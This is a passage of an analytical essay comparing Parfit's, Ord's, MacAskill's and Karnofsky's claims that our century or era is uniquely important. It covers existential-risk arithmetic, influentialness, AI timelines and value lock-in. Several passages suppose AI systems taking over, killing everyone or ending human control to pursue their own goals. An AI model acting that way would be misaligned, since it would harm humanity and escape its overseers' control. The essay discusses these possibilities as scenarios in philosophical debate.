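Like MacAskill, Thorstad thinks that settling space would do little against the largest risks. Settlements many light years apart might have years to prepare for a catastrophe elsewhere, but we are millennia from building them, and the table shows how much such a delay reduces the gain. Rendall's *Space settlement and the time of perils* (2024) criticises Thorstad's treatment of the subject, though Rendall too suspects that humanity won't last in the long run without "a real game-changer".

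AI might be one. Thorstad mentions in a footnote that it could end the time of perils by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage every other risk, but he leaves the argument aside as too large for his paper. That is a big gap, given how much of Ord's risk comes from AI. (The same entity could also impose the permanent dystopia that Ord fears.)

A simpler reason to expect AI risk to fall is that the main danger may come only once. If humanity keeps control when it first creates something more intelligent than itself, it may not face another 1 in 10 chance of losing control in the next century. But the rest of Ord's total, about 1 in 15, would remain. If the risk stayed at that level for ever, a 10 per cent cut in this century's risk would gain only 0.25v. So getting safely through the arrival of AI would not be enough unless the other risks also fell, perhaps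 with the AI's help.

*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* replies differently, arguing that nobody needs to be confident that the risk will fall. Suppose somebody sees a 1 per cent chance that the risk will fall to 1 in 10,000 after this century, and otherwise expects it to stay at one in six for ever. The expected gain from the 10 per cent cut is 0.01 × 167v + 0.99 × 0.1v, or about 1.8v, and nearly all of it comes from the unlikely case. A 1 per cent chance of the risk falling to one in a million instead would bring the expected gain back to about 167v. This is a good reason to think the work could be worth a great deal. But somebody who reasons this way still thinks it 99 per cent likely that we are not living in a time of perils that ends in safety.

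### A claim about danger

Ord says in his introduction that he will argue that we live during "the most important era of human history". In the interview he compares this era, the Precipice, to the Enlightenment or the Renaissance and expects it to last at most a handful of centuries, more than eighty years of which have already passed. His one in six estimate covers a single century. He expects the next century to be worse if people don't act, so ours need not be the most dangerous part of the Precipice.

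The comparison with the past is easier to defend than the one with the future, because nobody before 1945 lived with human-made risks of this kind. But the Precipice will have been the most dangerous era in human history whether it ends in extinction, which would leave no later era to compare it with, or in lasting security, which would make every later era safer. This would be false if the risk fell for a while and then climbed even higher, but existential security, as Ord defines it, rules that out.

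Ord thinks our time stands out for its danger. When Wiblin brought up MacAskill's arguments, Ord told him and his colleagues that those arguments address a broader claim. His own case was "narrower", and he had not framed it in terms of "being influential overall". He does see a connection between the two claims, since the century in which humanity died out would plausibly be the most important in its history, though perhaps not if nobody could have done anything about it. A century in which humanity reached existential security could also qualify.

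Ord has no doubt that the risk is unusually high. He gives no probability of reaching existential security, saying only that there is "a decent chance" that people will start to get their act together within a hundred years. For the broader claim that this is the most influential century, he suggests a starting probability closer to 1 in 20 than to 1 in a million.

Ord said in the interview that his case rests on the present level of risk "rather than necessarily the chances of existential security". Existential security is lasting safety, and it depends on what people do. The present level of risk is enough to show that we live in a dangerous time, whatever happens later. But if Thorstad's arithmetic is right, it cannot show that reducing the danger has astronomical value, because that value depends most on the chances of existential security.

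## MacAskill's most influential people

MacAskill chose a meaning of "important" that would help donors decide whether to "give now or give later", and he doesn't offer it as an interpretation of Parfit. Knowing how dangerous our time is isn't enough to make that decision, because someone in the future might be able to do more with the money.

MacAskill defines influentialness as how much expected good a person can do at a given time by directly spending one unit of resources. If people today are far more influential than their successors will be, that may outweigh a longtermist's reasons to wait before spending.

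### What one unit of resources can do

The measure comes from a model by the economist Philip Trammell. In the model, the good that altruists do at a time depends on how much they spend, how quickly returns diminish, and a scale factor for the quality of the opportunities. MacAskill's measure of influentialness is the scale factor. Suppose the good done equals the scale factor times the square root of the amount spent. In a century with a scale factor of 1, altruists who spend 100 units do 1 × 10 = 10 units of good. In a later century with a scale factor of 3, altruists who spend 10,000 units do 3 × 100 = 300 units of good.

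By this measure the later century is three times as influential, but an extra unit would do more good in the earlier one. It would add about 0.05 there, compared with only 0.015 in the later century, where others have already taken the best opportunities. So "how much good one unit can do" might mean either the scale factor or the effect of one more unit. A commenter on MacAskill's 2019 post imagined a century in which people make the future permanently safe, with so many altruists helping that no easy opportunities remain. It would be odd to call that century uninfluential, but a single donor deciding when to give needs to know the effect of one more unit.

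Opportunities also differ between people alive at the same time. A farmer in a remote part of the Central African Republic may live at the most influential time in history but have no access to the opportunities that make it influential. MacAskill therefore applies the measure to a particular person at a particular time, so it can help decide who should receive resources as well as when.

MacAskill defines people's influence by the good they can do, whether or not they do it. If someone in 1910 had known what Hitler would go on to do and could have discouraged him from entering politics, they would have been highly influential by this definition, even if they chose not to.

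To be influential, people must also know enough to use their opportunity. MacAskill imagines a hunter-gatherer who had an opportunity to shape the whole future of the human race but could not have known it. He calls such a time pivotal but not influential. We too could be living at a pivotal time but fail to be influential because we don't understand what to do about it. Later people might have worse opportunities than we do but be more influential because they know more.

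We use our own probabilities when we compare ourselves with later people. Suppose you think you have a 60 per cent chance of finding the right use for a unit of resources, and that somebody in the future would have an 80 per cent chance. The unit is worth 1 if put to the right use and nothing otherwise. By your estimates, its expected value is 0.6 if you use it and 0.8 if they do, so you should pass it on and be willing to give up as much as 0.2 in expected value to do so.

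The same method works when the opportunities may change. If your best option is worth 1, and a later person has an even chance of having an option worth 2 or 0.5, the unit is worth 1.25 to them, so you should wait. If their chance of the better option is only 10 per cent, the unit is worth 0.65 to them, so you should spend it yourself. MacAskill admits that it is somewhat cold-hearted to think of future people as "machines for converting resources into good outcomes".

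Finally, MacAskill counts only direct spending. If investment counted, earlier people would always have an advantage, because they could let the money grow and hand a larger sum to whoever could use it best. When he says that people in 1600 were less influential than we are, he means that they could do less good by spending a given sum themselves, even if they could have done a great deal by investing it for us.

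### From the most influential time to the most influential people

When MacAskill published the post on 3 September 2019, the claim was that we are living at the most influential time ever. To compare two times, he asked whether you would rather give an extra unit of resources to a longtermist altruist living at the first or to one living at the second, if they had to spend it on direct work. He suggested a megajoule of stored energy as a unit that would make sense in any era. It might be grain in the past, oil today and antimatter in the future.

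This already differed from asking when the most important things happen. The twentieth century may have been more important than the seventeenth, but by MacAskill's figures the seventeenth had only a fifth as many people, so an altruist living then might have had more direct influence.

MacAskill acknowledged in the post that he was combining how pivotal a moment is with how much people can do about it. In an interview for 80,000 Hours a few months later, published by Wiblin and Harris (2020) as *Will MacAskill on the moral case against ever leaving the house*, he said he would probably separate the two ideas if he wrote the post again. Wiblin, the interviewer, gave an example of a moment that is pivotal without being influential. If a random number generator were about to determine the future and nobody could stop it, much would depend on that moment, but an extra person could make no difference.

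A time can also be the most influential without being a turning point. In the comments on his post, MacAskill described a world in which nobody can affect the very long run. The most influential time would then be whenever people knew best how to turn resources into short-term benefits, presumably far in the future.

In the same comments, Ord argued that the calculation should count people, or years of life, instead of centuries, since he reckoned that about one in twenty of all the people who have ever lived are alive now. MacAskill agreed that there was a strong case for this and suggested changing the claim to "I am among the (say) 100,000 most influential people ever", which he thought seemed even more striking. A crowded century is more likely to contain important events, but each person in it has a smaller share in them, and a claim about people takes account of both.

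Another commenter, William Kiely, prompted MacAskill to make the vast future an explicit part of the claim. Kiely pointed out that if our century is the last, it must also be the most influential one remaining, so the probability that it is the most influential can't be lower than the probability that it is the last. MacAskill conceded that he had made a mistake in his calculation, and replied that longtermists could assume a future with a very large population, because those are the futures that matter for their decisions. In March 2020 he added a note to the post, restating the claim to say both that we live in the most influential century and that we have an enormous future ahead of us.

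MacAskill had made both changes by September 2020, when he released the first version of his chapter. The resulting claim, which he calls HH, is that of "a truly astronomical number of people who will ever live", we are "among the very most influential". He suggests that "very most" could mean the top million. He gives no probability for HH, though in 2019 he had put the probability of the claim about our century at between 0.1 and 1 per cent, while warning that the range felt made up and unstable.

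About eight billion people are alive, so at most one in 8,000 could belong to the top million. "We" must therefore mean people who can find the best opportunities and use them, such as the altruists MacAskill is advising, rather than everybody. HH is also only a claim about rank, so it could be true even if influentialness varied too little from person to person for the ranking to matter much.

Greg Lewis, another commenter, pointed out that a donor choosing between spending and saving need only compare the present with times to which they could pass resources, perhaps the next thousand years. MacAskill accepts the point and states a second claim, Restricted-HH, that we are among the very most influential of "the very large number of people who will live over the coming 1000 years" (perhaps billions or hundreds of billions). He considers Restricted-HH much more plausible than HH at the outset,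 but argues against it too.

### How HH goes beyond Parfit

MacAskill describes HH as "somewhat bolder" than Parfit's claim. It is bolder in several ways, and together they make a large difference.

Parfit's claim covers the next few centuries, while HH is about people alive today. If the decisive events happen in 2250, Parfit will be right and HH will probably be false. MacAskill narrows the period deliberately, because it makes little difference to somebody deciding what to do today whether the most influential time is one century away or ten. Either would be a reason to save.

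HH also ranks individuals, whereas Parfit compares periods. A period could be the most important in history even if influence over it were spread so evenly among ten billion people that no one had much.

Parfit calls his period dangerous and decisive. HH requires two things he doesn't claim: that an extra unit of resources would make an unusual difference to how the period turns out, and that somebody knows how to use one well. If humanity's fate depended on a process that nobody understood until it was over, the century when this happened would fit Parfit's description, but the people living in it would resemble the hunter-gatherer.

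The remaining difference is that HH requires humanity to survive and become enormously numerous, whereas Parfit's claim could be true even if humanity died out within the period he described.

MacAskill thinks Parfit would have accepted a conditional version of HH: if civilisation survives the next few centuries, we are among the very most influential people ever, out of trillions upon trillions. He doesn't suppose that Parfit would have called HH itself very likely, but he infers that Parfit would have given it a probability of more than 10 per cent, unless Parfit considered our destruction extremely likely.

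That inference multiplies the probability of the conditional claim by the probability that humanity survives. Somebody who is certain of the conditional claim and gives humanity an even chance of survival should give HH a probability of 50 per cent. But Parfit's texts give little reason to think he would have been certain of the conditional claim. If he had expected the critical period to last three centuries, and had no view about which of them would matter most, he might have given the claim a probability of one in three. With an even chance of survival, the probability of HH would then be about 17 per cent. It would be lower still if he doubted that a person could do much with an extra unit of resources.

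### If we knew that HH was true

Parfit and Ord think our time is special partly because humanity might not survive it. Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that HH presupposes that humanity survives. If we knew that HH was true, we would know that humanity would last for a very long time, so there would be no urgency about preventing extinction this century, whereas Parfit thinks this is when preventing it is most urgent.

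The difficulty seems more fundamental, because influentialness depends on our own probabilities. Someone who is certain that humanity will survive should expect to do no good by trying to make survival more likely. If we were influential because we could prevent extinction, learning that HH was true would remove the reason for believing it. Our influence would have to come from something else, such as affecting which values get locked in.

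Mogensen suggests replacing the actual number of future people with the expected number. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that humanity will soon die out and a 10 per cent chance that a trillion trillion people will follow us. The expected number of future people is then a hundred billion trillion, which is still astronomical. So this person could accept the revised claim while believing that extinction is probably close. Mogensen argues that the revision also undermines the case that HH is too improbable to believe.

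Kiely had made a related reply to MacAskill's suggestion that longtermists simply assume a large future population. Humanity might soon face a challenge that it must overcome to flourish for billions of years. If people saved their money for later instead of spending it on this challenge, and humanity died out, the future population would be small. But their choice would have mattered enormously, because they could have made it large. This seems right, because the futures that matter for a decision include those that a bad decision would cut short.

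The conditional version of HH also avoids the problem. A person can believe that, if humanity survives, we are among the most influential people ever, and still think survival is far from certain.

### Whose beliefs count

MacAskill says that the probabilities in his definition are ours, but he also argues that people in the past had little influence because they were ignorant. Mogensen finds these two claims hard to reconcile. If we judge the past by our own probabilities, ignorance reduced how much expected good people knew they could do, but not how much they could do. Mistaken moral beliefs raise a similar problem, because they make people less likely to choose the best option but don't remove it.

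Suppose a town councillor in 1600 has money for one project. A clean well would save fifty lives, but he believes witches are summoning storms, so he pays for a trial that ends in the execution of an innocent woman. If influentialness depends on what a person can do, he had a good deal of it, because he could have saved fifty people.

Mogensen suggests solving this problem by asking how much good past people would have done if they had tried to do the most good. We would use their beliefs to work out what they would have chosen, and our own to calculate the expected good of that choice. If the councillor would still have paid for the trial, his score falls below zero. The hunter-gatherer also gets a low score, as MacAskill intends.

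The definition in MacAskill's 2019 post comes closer to this. Before deciding whether to give somebody a unit of resources, you would consider what that person would do with it and judge the result by your own standards. But the definition requires you to imagine a longtermist altruist at each time, and for most of history there were none. Carl Shulman, whom MacAskill credits as an influence on the post, noted that you must add at least a minimal form of longtermism to the past. The answer will depend on how much modern knowledge you add with it. MacAskill agreed that this was tricky, and wondered whether he was trying to pack too much into one concept.

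### Spending and investing

Mogensen thinks the deepest problems come from the distinction between direct spending and investment. The two things MacAskill counts as investment are financial investment and time spent increasing the number of impartial altruists. Money spent on recruiting altruists, or time spent making existing altruists more powerful, would be natural additions, but MacAskill gives no principle for deciding what else belongs.

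MacAskill also suggests that people in 1600 may have had one good opportunity to shape the long-run future, by influencing the values of their time, for instance through religious institutions. If this made them influential, it must count as direct spending. So persuading people that courts shouldn't use torture would be direct spending, while persuading them to become impartial altruists would be investment. Mogensen grants that this isn't a contradiction but wonders why anyone would draw the line there.

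In 2019, a reader asked MacAskill how he classified the founding of the world religions. He conceded that the distinction between direct work and investment was less crisp than he would like. He said that spreading a religion was partly direct work but more like investment, so he should remove the Axial Age, when the roots of several major religions formed, from his list of possible influential times. His later remark about religious institutions seems to imply the opposite.

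Mogensen points out that a longtermist can't use the obvious definition of investing, which is using resources to benefit the distant future, because for a longtermist almost all worthwhile spending aims at distant effects. On this definition, stopping an engineered plague this year would count as investment, since most of the people who benefit will live much later, and so it would add nothing to our influentialness. Longtermism alone would also imply that we should invest, whereas MacAskill thinks it creates only a presumption that we should.

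Commenters on MacAskill's post had already noticed this difficulty. One called reducing extinction risk "the mother of all punting strategies", because it leaves every other problem to later generations. Another replied that preventing extinction benefits all later generations directly, while investment helps mainly through what people do at the most influential times.

That reply may be the best way to save the distinction, because it doesn't depend on how distant the benefits are. Money in a fund does good only if a later trustee spends it well, while the good done by stopping a plague doesn't depend on such a decision. Some cases would still be unclear. A third commenter considered the possibility that only about seventy people first settled North America. If one of them helped to hunt a bison, that was direct work, investment and self-interest at once.

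"More influential" could mean two things. Mogensen asks whether we should compare how much good direct spending does at each time, or how much more good it does than investing would. Suppose a unit of resources spent directly in 1600 did 1 unit of good, and investing it would have done the same, while today both figures are 10. On the first reading, we are ten times as influential as people in 1600. On the second, we are equally influential, because direct spending has no advantage over investing at either time.

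Mogensen thinks MacAskill relies on the first reading when he argues that influentialness has been rising and will probably keep rising. The second reading fits the decision MacAskill set out to help with, since a donor has to choose between spending and investing today. If spending and investing had always been equally good, the rise would give that donor no reason to prefer either.

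## Karnofsky's most important century

Karnofsky was already basing grants on his answer to the question that interested MacAskill. He had co-founded Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder whose staff believed that ours could well be the most important century of all time. In a 2021 interview, *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, he said that the reasoning existed mainly in conversations, on whiteboards and in private documents, where sceptics couldn't examine it. His colleagues wrote up parts of it in long technical reports, which Karnofsky then brought together in the *Most Important Century* series on his blog, Cold Takes.

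Karnofsky argues that humanity, or something that replaces it, could eventually build a stable civilisation across the whole galaxy. He thinks AI that automates research will probably arrive this century and could bring that future about far sooner than most people expect. What happens this century may therefore determine what kind of civilisation fills the galaxy.

### A civilisation that fills the galaxy

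Karnofsky's main example is a civilisation of digital people. A digital person is a computer simulation of somebody, detailed enough to react to everything just as that person would. Digital people could copy themselves, think faster than we do and live anywhere a computer can run, which would make it much easier to settle other planets.

Digital people could also make it possible to keep a society the same for billions of years. No ruler has managed this, because rulers die and their successors want other things, they can't watch everyone, and changes in the climate or a shortage of resources can upset their plans. Digital people need not age or die. Whoever controlled the computers could see everything on them, keep several copies of anything important, and restore an earlier copy whenever something changed, such as which religion was dominant. Karnofsky finds this disturbing because a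 dictatorship could use it to last indefinitely, though a society could also use it to protect human rights permanently.

In Parfit's example, a war that kills everyone ends history. A hostile AI that killed everyone might instead spread through the galaxy, and its goals would then shape the next few billion years.

Karnofsky thinks there is a more than 50 per cent chance that one of the obstacles he can think of will prevent a galactic civilisation. Settling other planets may be impossible, people may not want to do it, or humanity may destroy itself first and leave no intelligent machines behind. But he thinks it would be strangely confident to rule out such a civilisation, given how recently people built the first computers and spacecraft.

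### Our era and our century

In *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, Karnofsky draws a timeline of the galaxy from nearly 14 billion years ago to about 1.4 billion years from now, by which time spacecraft no faster than today's could have reached the galaxy's edge. If he is right about where we are heading, we live at the very start of the tiny fraction of that history in which the galaxy goes from nearly lifeless to largely populated.

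He then imagines somebody who agrees that people will spread through the galaxy but expects it to take another 100,000 years. He writes that the difference between their timelines "isn't even a pixel". If the line is 1,500 pixels wide, each pixel covers about ten million years, so the delay takes up a hundredth of a pixel, and we live at an astonishing time on either view.

This supports a claim about our era but not about our century. A hundred thousand years contains a thousand centuries, and someone who accepts everything in the drawing can still think the expansion is equally likely to begin in any of them, which gives ours a one-in-a-thousand chance. Karnofsky said in the interview that we seem to be "in the most important pixel", but a pixel on this line covers about 100,000 centuries. He grants that the slower timeline is less urgent for our generation, but adds that even faint effects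 of what we do now might matter enormously in the end.

In *The "most important century" blog post series*, a summary of his argument on Cold Takes, Karnofsky writes that we live in "a special century, not just a special era", and points to economic growth. The world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for as long as anyone alive can remember, far faster than for most of history. If it grew by 2 per cent a year for another 8,200 years, it would be more than 10⁷⁰ times its present size, and the galaxy has only about 10⁷⁰ atoms. So growth must eventually slow down, collapse, or speed up until it reaches some limit.

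The growth figures show that the last two centuries or so are unusual, but they don't distinguish the twenty-first, because by the same arithmetic growth could continue for about 8,000 more years before the economy reached an absurd size. Karnofsky's case for this century depends on growth speeding up soon, and his argument for that speedup relies on AI.

### How research could speed itself up

For most of history, Karnofsky argues, people's ideas let them produce more food, the extra food supported more people, and more people had more ideas. Growth therefore accelerated. About two centuries ago people began to have fewer children as they became richer, which broke the loop, and growth has been roughly steady since. (Economists disagree about whether growth really accelerated smoothly or jumped when people took up farming and again when they took up industry. Karnofsky thinks his case would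 be somewhat weaker if it jumped, but would still stand.)

To show what would happen if the loop came back, he imagines a machine that instantly copies people. A hundred people produce one unit of goods each, every ten units pay for one copy, and in the first year the people's new ideas raise productivity by 5 per cent. Output would keep growing by 5 per cent a year without the machine, but with it there are 110 people in the second year, each producing 1.05 units. If the number of ideas keeps pace with the number of people, output grows by about 16 per cent in the first year, 33 per cent in the ninth and nearly 100 per cent in the fourteenth. If ideas became harder to find, growth would be slower, and it would accelerate only if the population grew faster than the difficulty.

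The right kind of AI could have the same effect as the copying machine. Karnofsky uses the name PASTA ("Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement") for AI that can do essentially everything people do to advance science and technology. Each advance would pay for more AIs, which would make further advances. In the interview he said that what we imagine taking 100,000 years could then take ten years, or even one. If that is right, the possible delay of a thousand centuries shrinks to almost nothing once somebody builds PASTA, and the most important century is the one in which that happens.

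### Two meanings and their probabilities

Karnofsky explains in an appendix on Cold Takes that "most important century" can mean two things. On Meaning 1, ours is the most important century of all time for humanity, because it brings a transition to a world where "humans as we know them" no longer do the most to shape events. For example, digital people might vastly outnumber us, or AI systems might take over and pursue goals of their own. This century would be our best chance to shape how that happens. Another century could be the most important for some other species. The most important century for chimpanzees may have been when humans began to emerge, and the one for whatever comes after us may be in the future.

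On Meaning 2, ours is the most important century of all time for all intelligent life in the galaxy. For this to be true, this century must bring both a transition and enough lock-in of values in civilisations that go on to fill the galaxy for billions of years.

Karnofsky's estimates depend on when transformative AI arrives, meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. In 2021 he gave it a chance of more than 10 per cent by 2036, about 50 per cent by 2060 and about two in three by 2100. If something like PASTA arrives this century, he wrote, Meaning 1 has at least a 50 per cent chance of being true and Meaning 2 at least a 25 per cent chance. Multiplying gives

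Meaning 1: 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3

Meaning 2: 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6.

Karnofsky meant these as rough minimum figures. Elsewhere in the series he puts the chance that this is the most important century "in one sense or another" at 15 to 30 per cent. So in 2021 he thought the claim in his title was probably false.

Karnofsky's two-in-three estimate came largely from "biological anchors", a method that Ajeya Cotra, then his colleague, had developed. She estimated how much computing it would take to train an AI model as big as a human brain to do the hardest things people do, and when somebody could afford it. A table on Cold Takes gives her results as about 50 per cent by 2055 and about 80 per cent by 2100. Karnofsky's figures were lower, partly because he thought such a striking claim carried a burden of proof.

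He knew that the method treats computing power as the only real obstacle, although suitable training data might prove harder to get, and that it leaves out breakthroughs that could make so much computing unnecessary. He therefore used it to decide which forecasts would surprise him, not to pick a year. For 2100 he could sympathise with any probability from one in three to 90 per cent. Starting from one in three would halve his results, to one in six for Meaning 1 and one in twelve for Meaning 2.

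He also cited a report that put the chance of transformative AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, based only on how long people had been trying to build it, how much they had invested and the fact that they had not yet succeeded. With that figure, the chances that this is the most important century in Karnofsky's two senses would be one in ten and one in twenty.

### What forecasters expect now

Most of these dates now look too late. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, discusses an investigation of the AI company Anthropic by METR, the AI evaluation organisation where she works. In her reading, AI has already pushed Anthropic past its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company defines this as progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation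 implies superintelligence within a year.

Forecasters still disagree, but about much earlier dates than in 2021. In Patel's (2026) interview *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029 above 50 per cent, while Ege Erdil puts it at around 20 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, twenty years before Karnofsky's even-odds date for transformative AI. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) collects many other forecasts that moved earlier that month, but notes that there are also many sceptics.

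In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin gives reasons for caution. AI has improved fastest at programming, where a computer can check automatically whether an answer works. It has done much worse in experiments where it has to run a real shop or café and deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025. In an interview that July, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he said that we are "potentially about to introduce the second advanced species ever". He thought there was a significant chance that AI able to do AI research would set off what he called a capabilities explosion, with progress much faster than anyone has seen.

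The earlier dates have a limited effect on Karnofsky's estimates. Even if transformative AI were certain to arrive this century, they would rise only to one in two for Meaning 1 and one in four for Meaning 2, the chances he gave if PASTA is developed. An early arrival should raise these chances somewhat, since AI that arrives in 2030 would have seventy years to transform the world before the century ends, rather than the ten it would have if it arrived in 2090. But most of the remaining doubt is about what such AI would do, which can't be resolved by forecasting when it will arrive.

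### The weak points Karnofsky concedes

Karnofsky thinks the weakest part of the series is its reliance on full automation. AI that does almost all the work of research might change the world far less than AI that does all of it. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, with four in the laboratory and six in trials on patients. If AI finishes the laboratory work overnight, the drug still takes six years, so progress is less than twice as fast. Karnofsky adds that the AI researchers whose forecasts he cites may have been picturing something slightly less capable than PASTA, with much smaller effects.

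Karnofsky replies that AI need not automate the whole economy. It might be enough for AI to keep improving computers, solar panels, space probes, and robots for mining and manufacturing, because these would supply the energy, materials and computing power for more AI. This is a reasonable answer to the drug example, since solar panels don't need trials on patients. But engineers still have to build prototypes and wait for test results, and he admits that he hasn't shown how AI could get through every step without such delays.

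Forecasters today disagree about whether AI that speeds up AI research will soon master other fields too. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that by the end of 2027 AI will match or exceed top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects to this forecast, accepting that AI is speeding up AI research but arguing that this doesn't show it will soon master everything else. People who expect a longer wait often think that collecting data in other fields will cause delays. This matters for Karnofsky's argument because PASTA has to automate science in general.

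Karnofsky also concedes that his treatment of lock-in is "pretty hand-wavy". Better technology could stop rulers from dying and let them watch everyone, but it wouldn't obviously stop one society from attacking another. He agrees with criticism on the blog Overcoming Bias that such rivalry might keep the world changing for ever, but gives three reasons why it might not. Whoever develops PASTA a few months before anyone else could gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead in technology, leaving them without rivals. The great powers might agree to divide up the galaxy, or settlements in space might be much easier to defend than to attack.

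Even continued rivalry might end predictably, with the hardest-working and most aggressive beings populating most of the galaxy. A third possibility is that the future stays open, perhaps because people deliberately act to preserve freedom and diversity. Karnofsky argues that if this century determines whether we get lock-in, rivalry or openness, there would be a good case for calling it the most important century for all intelligent life.

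This stretches Meaning 2, which he had defined in terms of locked-in values. It also conflicts with his claim in the same appendix that societies avoiding lock-in keep getting new chances to choose it, while even a few years under a society that wants lock-in could make it permanent. If so, a century that merely left the future open would have settled very little, and a later century in which somebody locked things in would have a better claim to be the most important. Openness would count as an outcome of this century only if people secured it so well that nobody could end it afterwards.

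Karnofsky thinks lock-in is the less serious of his two weak points, because Meaning 1 doesn't depend on it. Even if nothing became permanent, this could still be the last chance for people like us to shape what comes next.

### Is the claim too vague to test?

A more basic complaint from critics of the series is that Karnofsky never explains how to tell whether one century is more important than another, whereas MacAskill has a measure, though an awkward one. Karnofsky's definition of Meaning 1 even includes the reason our century is supposed to qualify. Someone who wanted to compare the twenty-first century with the sixteenth or the thirtieth wouldn't know what to look for.

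The critics also say the claim shifts. The title is about a century, but in the opening essay Karnofsky treats a delay of a thousand centuries as too small to see. He writes that this "could" be the most important century, which might mean a chance of one in ten or nine in ten, and he gives figures only in later posts. In the appendix on the phrase's meaning, he says he chose it largely "as a wake-up call about how high the stakes seem to be". If something even more remarkable happened five billion years from now, the phrase would be wrong, but he would still think the general idea of the series "importantly right". To a critic, this can look like a way to avoid ever admitting a mistake.

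Some of this criticism is fair. The opening essay does blur the era and the century, and the lack of a measure makes Meaning 2 particularly hard to assess, because it requires a comparison with centuries billions of years away. Meaning 1 is easier to assess because people can lose their place as the main force in the world only once, unless they later regain it. If that happens this century, it would be hard for any other century to be as important.

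Karnofsky also explains what he means by importance more clearly than his critics allow. In his summary on Cold Takes, he says he means not only that significant events will occur, but that people alive this century could greatly affect the lives of a vast number of future people, if they understand their situation well enough to find actions that help. In a footnote he grants that people in earlier centuries affected this future too, but he thinks their effects were more chaotic and less predictable than those of people closer to the transition. For Karnofsky, then, a century is important when the people living in it can steer what follows. This is close to MacAskill's idea of influence, though Karnofsky applies it to everyone alive in a century and doesn't ask what one more unit of resources would do.

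But if that is what he means, his probabilities may be too high. The one in three for Meaning 1 seems to be roughly the chance that the transition happens this century. His fuller sense also requires people to find helpful actions, a condition he calls "a big 'if'". If they had only an even chance of meeting it, the chance that this century is the most important in that sense would fall to about one in six.

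The remark about the wake-up call makes it hard to accuse Karnofsky of hiding anything. It also means that his main message, that AI could transform the world within decades and that too few people were preparing for it, doesn't depend on the literal claim. Arguments against that claim, such as the argument that any one century is very unlikely to be the most important, therefore don't refute the message. He kept "most important" because he thought a weaker phrase such as "extraordinarily important century" wouldn't convey it.

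### A transition that could go well or badly

Karnofsky's period is a single calendar century, much shorter than Parfit's next few centuries or Ord's Precipice, though even that may be too long. He imagines the first bacteria announcing the most important five billion years, someone in the Scientific Revolution announcing the most important millennium, and a digital person in 2080 announcing the most important decade. "And they could all be right!" he adds. This is possible because the periods differ in length, so the most important decade can fall within the most important millennium.

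Karnofsky compares our century with every other century, past and future. Meaning 1 considers only what matters for humans as they are now, while Meaning 2 covers all intelligent life in the galaxy, including beings who may live billions of years from now and have nothing in common with us. This second comparison is much wider than Ord's.

For Karnofsky, the century is important because it is decisive, whether or not it is dangerous. He writes that it is "very unclear whether this would be a good or bad thing". A peaceful change to a happy world of digital people would make Meaning 1 true, and so would an AI that killed everyone. His one in three therefore can't be compared directly with Ord's one in six, because Ord estimates the chance of a catastrophe, while Karnofsky estimates the chance of a transition that might turn out wonderfully. Karnofsky also isn't sure that spreading through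 the galaxy would be good, especially if it stopped other forms of life from evolving. In the 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he gave roughly even odds of things going well if humanity remains reckless.

He is almost as unsure about what anyone should do, because many possible actions could make matters worse. He ends the series with a "call to vigilance" rather than a call to action. He asks readers to do whatever seems helpful on almost any view, and otherwise to put themselves in a better position to act later, for example by learning about AI or moving into a relevant career. In MacAskill's terms, much of that looks more like investment than direct spending.

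## Which of the four claims follow from which

Karnofsky and MacAskill give similar advice, so it isn't obvious how much they disagree. To find out, it helps to ask about each claim the five questions that the football supporter had to answer.

| Claim | How long is the period? | Compared with what? | Important in what respect? | How probable? | On what condition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parfit's hinge of history | The next few centuries | All of human history, past and future | Danger and decisiveness together | No figure | None |
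| Ord's Precipice | From 1945 until people bring the risk down or die out, probably a few centuries | Earlier eras, and later ones if safety follows | Danger of humanity destroying itself | No doubt that the risk is high; 1 in 6 for a catastrophe within a hundred years | None for the danger |
| Karnofsky's Meaning 1 | This century | Every other century, for humans as we know them | Best chance to shape what replaces us as the main force in the world | About 1 in 3 (2021) | Transformative AI arrives this century |
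| Karnofsky's Meaning 2 | This century | Every other century, for all intelligent life in the galaxy | Fixing the values of civilisations that last billions of years | About 1 in 6 (2021) | The same, plus value lock-in |
| MacAskill's HH | Our own lifetimes | Everyone who will ever live | Expected good from directly spending one unit of resources | "Quite unlikely" | Humanity survives and becomes astronomically numerous |

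The four claims look more alike than they are because the periods they describe overlap. Ord makes a similar point about the Precipice and the Anthropocene, the proposed geological epoch of human influence on the planet. Both might officially begin with the first atomic test, but geologists would choose that date mainly for convenience, while Ord chooses it because the bomb threatened our survival.

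One claim entails another if there is no possible future in which the first is true and the second false. A single such future, however unlikely, therefore shows that an inference fails. Here are five invented futures. Three of them involve a risk of extinction that would leave no intelligent machines behind, and those three leave open whether AI transforms the world.

| Future | Parfit | Ord | Meaning 1 | Meaning 2 | HH |
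|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Passing danger.** The risk is 1 in 6 this century and very low afterwards, and effort now can lower it. | True | True | Undecided | Undecided | True if humanity survives and nobody later has better opportunities |
| **Constant danger.** The risk is 1 in 6 in every century. | Depends on "most dangerous" | True | Undecided | False | False |
| **Later peak.** The risk is 1 in 6 in this century and the next, 1 in 2 in the one after, then very low. | True | True | Undecided | Undecided | Probably false |
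| **Peaceful lock-in.** AI ends human control this century and locks in values, with little risk of extinction. | Depends on "dangerous" | Depends on whether the lock-in is a catastrophe | True | True if the lock-in lasts | Undecided |
| **Open future.** AI transforms this century, nothing becomes permanent, and larger transformations follow under wiser people. | Undecided | Undecided | Depends on "humans as we know them" | False | False |

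"Undecided" means the description leaves out a fact we would need. "Depends" means the answer changes with how one reads a vague phrase.

### Passing danger

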